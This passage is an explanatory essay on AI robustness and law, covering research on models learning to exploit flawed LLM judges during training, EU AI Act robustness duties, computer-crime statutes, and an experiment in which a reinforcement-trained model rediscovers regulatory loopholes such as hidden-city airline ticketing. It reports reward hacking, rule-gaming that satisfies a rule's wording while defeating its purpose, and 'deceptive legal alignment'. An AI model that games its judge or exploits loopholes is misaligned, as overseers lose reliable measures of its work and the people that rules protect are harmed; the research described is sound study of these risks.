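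The comparison is weaker where someone is looking for faults. An attacker can choose a fault that the inspector missed and use it on every copy of the system, whereas metal fatigue does not depend on which parts were inspected. Bacteria pose a similar problem when they evolve resistance to an antibiotic, so doctors monitor resistance for as long as the drug is in use rather than relying on the original trial. Developers whose AI systems face determined attackers would likewise need to keep testing after release.

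Official guidance in the United States has so far concentrated on describing the threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the standards institute NIST, classifies attacks and defines terms. It covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, the stages of a system's life at which attacks occur, and ways to reduce the harm. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. This addresses one weakness of the defence papers, many of which never stated clearly what their attacker could do. However, developers cannot determine from a shared vocabulary how much testing is enough.

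Better testing can reveal that a system lacks an adequate defence, but it cannot provide one, and an adequate defence may not exist. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no existing defence satisfactorily combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work at large scale against the range of attacks that current systems face.

### Predicting which flaws training will exploit

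Training can act as a search for flaws, as when a model learns to exploit a faulty checker in reinforcement learning. When a simple program cannot grade the answers, developers often use a language model as the checker, or judge. An audit before training can reveal that a judge accepts certain worthless answers, but there may be many such flaws, and listing them does not show which ones matter.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an audit could predict the flaw that a model would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, combines two rates:

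exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers in each step. It uses flaw A in 3% of them, and the judge accepts 60% of these, which gives about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step. It uses flaw B in only 1%, and the judge accepts 90% of these, which gives about 2.3. Training should strengthen A first, even though the judge is worse at catching B, because the model uses A more often.

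The team ran 36 main training experiments with seven judges and 14 known types of worthless answer. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of them. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. For six further experiments, the researchers chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two components predicted different results. They recorded the predictions in advance, and those based on exposure were correct in all six.

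A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. In one comparison on hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the particular worthless answers that the model produced, and average accuracy again did not reflect the errors that mattered.

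Exposure predicts how the process starts better than how it continues. In several runs, the first flaw was replaced by a second that had low exposure before training. In the two experiments that blocked the flaw a model had exploited first, the model exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 training steps in one experiment and 20 in the other, out of 300.

The experiments were also artificial because the model, which was small at 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the worthless answers by itself. Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them, and in the main experiments these answers made up about a quarter of the examples. In the three control runs without this training, the model exploited nothing. The audit can also rank only flaws that somebody has already listed, and a larger model might find others.

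## Legal safeguards: statutes, loopholes and duties

Most law on AI binds the people who build, sell or use it. A statute can require developers to protect a classifier against adversarial examples, but they cannot comply if nobody has invented a defence. A newer proposal is to train AI systems to follow the law themselves, but a system that learns to score well under written rules may learn to exploit gaps in their wording.

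### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or university applications, or that form part of a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the article's robustness paragraph covers unintentional errors and faults, while its cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate attempts by outsiders to alter a system's behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks that developers must take measures against.

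The Act therefore uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. It counts resistance to adversarial examples as cybersecurity, and uses robustness to mean roughly the ability to cope with natural shifts such as fog. EU documents from 2019 and 2020 treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and one of the Act's non-binding recitals still does. Nolte and colleagues point out a conflict with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. A certificate under that older law can nevertheless count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

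The distinction matters because improving one quality can damage the other, as when adversarial training lowered accuracy in the fog test described earlier. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both but sets no rule for balancing them.

### What "appropriate" can mean

No known classifier withstands every attack, so the Act cannot sensibly require complete protection. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the duty is proportionate, meaning technical measures must suit the risks and circumstances. Under Article 8, compliance should also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

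If "appropriate" means as good as the best available defence, the standard may be low, since the leading CIFAR-10 classifier still gets more than a quarter of pictures wrong under attack. If it means safe enough for the intended use, some uses may be unlawful until better defences exist. For example, a hospital's scan reader might be too easy to fool to be used to decide insurance claims, where people have a motive to cheat.

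The duty can also be read more practically, because the Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models, and the cybersecurity paragraph mentions detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. Under this reading, a developer could keep a fragile classifier but have a person check doubtful scans, compare them with other records and limit how often someone may resubmit an altered picture. This reading fits the technical evidence best because it does not depend on a perfect classifier, but no court has yet interpreted the duty.

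Technical standards will probably settle much of the question. Once the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by 30 April 2025, but in February 2025 Nolte and colleagues expected the work to take a few years.

A badly chosen test could give legal protection to a weak defence. If a standard had required 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, the 2024 defence that combined several resolutions would have narrowly passed, although attacks designed for it usually succeeded. Requiring an independent tester to design an attack for each system would guard against this, but would cost more and make the outcome harder to predict.

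### When the duty applies

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt unless their developers later significantly change the design.

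The duty will not apply directly to the self-driving car in the earlier examples, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate approval rules. However, the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it revises those rules.

### Is fooling a classifier hacking?

Computer-crime law targets attackers rather than developers, but legislators wrote most of it with break-ins and viruses in mind. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation and intentionally causing unauthorised "damage" by transmitting information or code. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or system.

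Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does not access a computer, so the offence of unauthorised access does not fit the conduct well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either open or closed. It held that a police officer who searched a database in return for a bribe had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, uploading an altered picture to a website that accepts pictures from anyone is probably not unauthorised access.

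The damage offence is a closer match, since the attacker makes the software give a wrong answer. But the program runs as before and correctly processes the pixels it receives, so a court might find no impairment. It is also doubtful whether light reflected from a sign counts as a transmission.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may cover more of these cases. It prohibits unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program, even if the person never gains access to the computer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a court held that a company's implied consent to receive emails did not extend to millions of them sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a website's operator likewise consents to receive ordinary pictures but not ones designed to defeat the site's filter. But such a broad reading might also criminalise a protester who wears patterned clothing to confuse face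 recognition, or a researcher who tests a company's defences without permission.

The question may matter little in practice for road signs, because tampering with a sign and endangering drivers are already offences. It matters more when the classifier's error is the only harm, as when someone gets a prohibited picture past a content filter.

### Training a model inside a rulebook

An AI system that is meant to follow the law may exploit loopholes in it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, observe that regulations resemble the rewards used in reinforcement learning, because both define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but only partly express their purpose. They built 72 simulated regulatory settings to test whether a model would exploit the difference between the rules and their purpose.

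Thirty-two of the settings reproduce real regulations as they stood before legislators, courts or companies closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 put the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model cannot rely on its knowledge of real institutions.

One of the historical settings concerns airline tickets. A traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination, but the airline may punish breaches of its contract. Training proceeds as follows:

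1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring system and any patches added so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees this list.
3. A plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of 0. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
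4. The training program makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Each successful exploit becomes a new patch, which the model sees in the next round.

Suppose two of the six plans break a patch, and the four valid ones include one with a record score. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the valid plans receive 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 2. The average of all six is 0.75, so training strongly reinforces the record plan and discourages the weakest valid one, even though it obeys the patches. A plan must obey the patches to earn any reward, but the rest of its reward depends entirely on its score.

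The main experiment ran for ten rounds and produced 60 plans per setting. One airline plan was to use "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The plan included keeping the frequent-flyer account off the booking and taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final destination.

### What the 61% measures

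In the paper's best-known result, a model trained with reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes with a precision of 90.85%. Both figures cover only the 32 historical settings. The first is recall, the share of the removed amendments that matched at least one of the model's plans. Precision is the share of plans that matched an amendment. The comparison methods used the same model without further training.

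| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of plans | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

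Most of the recall was available before any reinforcement learning. If each setting had ten amendments, which is consistent with the percentages, training raised the number found from 172 to 196 out of 320. In the invented worlds, training gave a worse result than asking for one batch of plans. The results support the claim that models can find loopholes without being told to look for them, but give weaker support to the idea that reinforcement learning creates this ability.

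The model may have recalled some of its historical rediscoveries from pretraining. The airline tricks are well known, and it had probably read about many of the amendments. In a setting about drug patents, its plans led to patches in roughly the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by measures that Congress has only debated. A model that had read about the debate could produce the same sequence, though Liu and colleagues present it as a sign that the model can anticipate reform.

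Memory of particular laws cannot explain the results in the invented worlds. Some evidence also suggests that training teaches a general skill. The best version of the model trained only on historical settings did more than 15 percentage points better on the other two groups than models trained on those groups directly, but picking the best version after the fact biases the comparison in that model's favor.

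The counting method is also lenient. A single airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments because it listed many tricks. People checked 100 of the automatic judgments and agreed with 93. In three of the seven disputed cases, the automatic judge had counted a plan as exploiting a loophole when the plan only did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

The simulation is simpler than a legal system in ways that probably favour the model. No court can reject a plan for defeating the purpose of a rule, and nobody investigates or sues. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage. They also checked whether the model had learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. When they showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, it was right only 53.7% of the time, close to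 chance.

### What happened after the patches

The team extended training to 100 rounds in five historical settings. The last column shows the share of plans that passed in the final round.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Plans passing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
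| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the model kept finding loopholes, and that its later plans often used the same exploit while following the wording of the patches more closely. Many patches had blocked the visible way of scoring points without removing the underlying loophole.

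Yet the table also suggests that patching worked to some extent. Only about one of the final 30 plans (six per round) passed, and no setting reached its best score after round 50. A regulator would care more about the harm that remains than about the number of loopholes found. But an airline contract with 54 extra clauses might be hard for honest passengers to follow, which the experiment did not measure.

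Other measures were less effective. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found. The model often refused a direct request to "hack this system", but almost never refused when asked only for a high score. When asked to review its own exploits, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

### How loopholes differ from adversarial examples

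Loopholes and adversarial examples both come from searching for cases where an imperfect proxy doesn't match what people want. A classifier's label is a proxy for the object in the picture, and a rule's wording is a proxy for its purpose. Ordinary behaviour may not reveal these mismatches because it doesn't involve searching for them. Patching a rule after each exploit also resembles adversarial training.

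An adversarial example makes a system perceive something that is not there, whereas someone who uses a legal loophole may describe the facts accurately. A hidden-city passenger, for example, holds a valid ticket. The fault is in the rule's wording, which a legislator can rewrite, but nobody can rewrite the few parameters that made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

People can also understand a loophole once they see it. A customs officer can follow an explanation of why a company split one shipment into two, whereas the change to the panda picture means nothing to a human viewer. Expert review is therefore more useful for laws than for altered images, provided someone examines the plan before it takes effect.

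Finally, a court can rule after the event that a scheme exploiting a tax loophole fails, and order repayment. That possibility reduces the reward for finding loopholes, but it helps much less when the harm is irreversible, as with a collision or the release of a dangerous virus.

Loopholes are a harder problem than adversarial images in one respect. Business plans have no equivalent of a perturbation budget, so nobody can prove that a statute is safe against all plans within a certain range. If a learned model decides whether a plan is lawful, just as the detector decided whether the crossing was occupied, the safeguard has both problems.

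### Rules, standards and anti-avoidance clauses

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed before people act, from standards, which leave a court to decide afterwards what was acceptable. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because the legislator must settle the details in advance, but they are easier to apply than standards, which leave each driver and each court to work out those details again.

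Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better for conduct that happens often. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The standard is cheaper for fewer than 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper for more.

People can also see exactly where a precise rule stops applying. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions of its chips that stayed just below the limit on how fast chips could exchange data. The government tightened the rule in 2023, and Nvidia produced another chip that complied with it.

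AI law has a similar weakness where it relies on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, developers could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Distillation could lower the figure further if regulators counted only the compute used to train the student model. The Act therefore adds a standard to the rule, allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold.

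An anti-avoidance clause applies the same idea to loopholes in general. It allows an authority to disregard an arrangement that satisfies the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. American courts reached a similar result without a clause in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory had created a company that existed for less than a week so that she could receive shares as part of a tax-free "reorganisation". The Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the words of the statute but held that the transaction was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had meant. Britain's general clause for tax, in force since 2013, covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

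Such clauses make the law less predictable and give officials more discretion. They also work best if unusual schemes are rare. If AI systems produce a thousand different schemes, legislators must write many more patches or courts must hold many more hearings. At the hypothetical $10,000 per case, those hearings would cost $10 million. AI could also reduce the cost of drafting and judging, so the balance between rules and standards may shift less than this suggests.

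Some anti-avoidance tests depend on why a person chose an arrangement, which is another difficulty when an AI assistant makes the choice. A traveller who asked only for the cheapest ticket may not have intended to avoid anything, and existing concepts of intention do not readily apply to the assistant. A test based on the arrangement's effect would be easier to apply.

### The case for legal alignment

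In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to follow the law themselves. They want this in addition to regulation of developers. For example, a coding assistant would check the licence of any picture it put on a website, whether or not copyright law applied to the assistant itself. Developers could also teach systems to interpret vague instructions the way judges interpret statutes, and could model an assistant's duties to its user on those in legal relationships, such as an employee's duties to an employer.

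The strongest argument for the proposal is legitimacy. AI companies currently write most of the principles that their models follow, with little public involvement. In a democracy, laws come from a process that citizens can influence and challenge. Law is also far more detailed than a company's list of principles, and legislatures and courts keep updating it. Kolt and colleagues still regard obeying the law as a minimum, because much harmful conduct is legal.

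Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law can act as a coach as well as an umpire. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date when a motor race has pushed the price to $1,000. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would direct the assistant to serve the customer's interests and not choose a worse room because the hotel paid OpenAI a higher commission. Criminal law would rule out hacking the hotel's system to get a lower price, even if the customer did not object.

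Boeglin also points out that a machine can learn from statutes and court decisions. These texts could form part of the "friendly dataset" that Wissner-Gross suggested, but they also record centuries of people successfully getting around the law. The untrained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment found over half of the historical loopholes, perhaps partly because its pretraining data included such material.

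### Can law keep up?

A sceptic would reply that legal alignment relies on training systems to comply with rules, which the experiment calls into question. The experiment's training loop penalised every breach of the patches, and the model responded by finding plans that complied with them. A developer who rewarded a system for passing tests of legal compliance could get the same result.

Kolt and colleagues recognise this danger and call it deceptive legal alignment. Their best answer is to train systems to respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, for example with rules like those that forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims, and to have testers look for cases that the standard tests miss. Liu and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not show that it would fail. But the training would need a way to measure respect for a law's purpose, and a model trained to judge that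 purpose would have weaknesses of its own.

They also reply that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients all the time, but this is a weaker argument because good lawyers are expensive. Many laws work tolerably well only because few people can afford the advice needed to avoid them. A cheap assistant could give that advice to millions of customers before a legislature met to discuss it. Private companies can also adopt new tools faster than courts or ministries, and can keep their schemes secret while the government publishes its drafts.

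Legal alignment addresses the problem of speed better, because fewer abusive schemes would reach the courts if widely used assistants declined to propose them. Ordinary regulation would still have to deal with people who use systems not trained to decline.

Governments also have advantages, since they can require disclosure of new schemes, rewrite the law, and decide which activities need a licence. Like the list of permitted DNA sequences described earlier, a licensing law leaves less room for loopholes, but it would be intolerable if it covered most of everyday life.

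Regulators could also use the same search before a law takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest running reinforcement learning against a draft and having legal experts check the results. In their test, the search would have missed almost two fifths of the loopholes that people later closed, but finding the rest before anyone could use them would still be much better than waiting for the damage.
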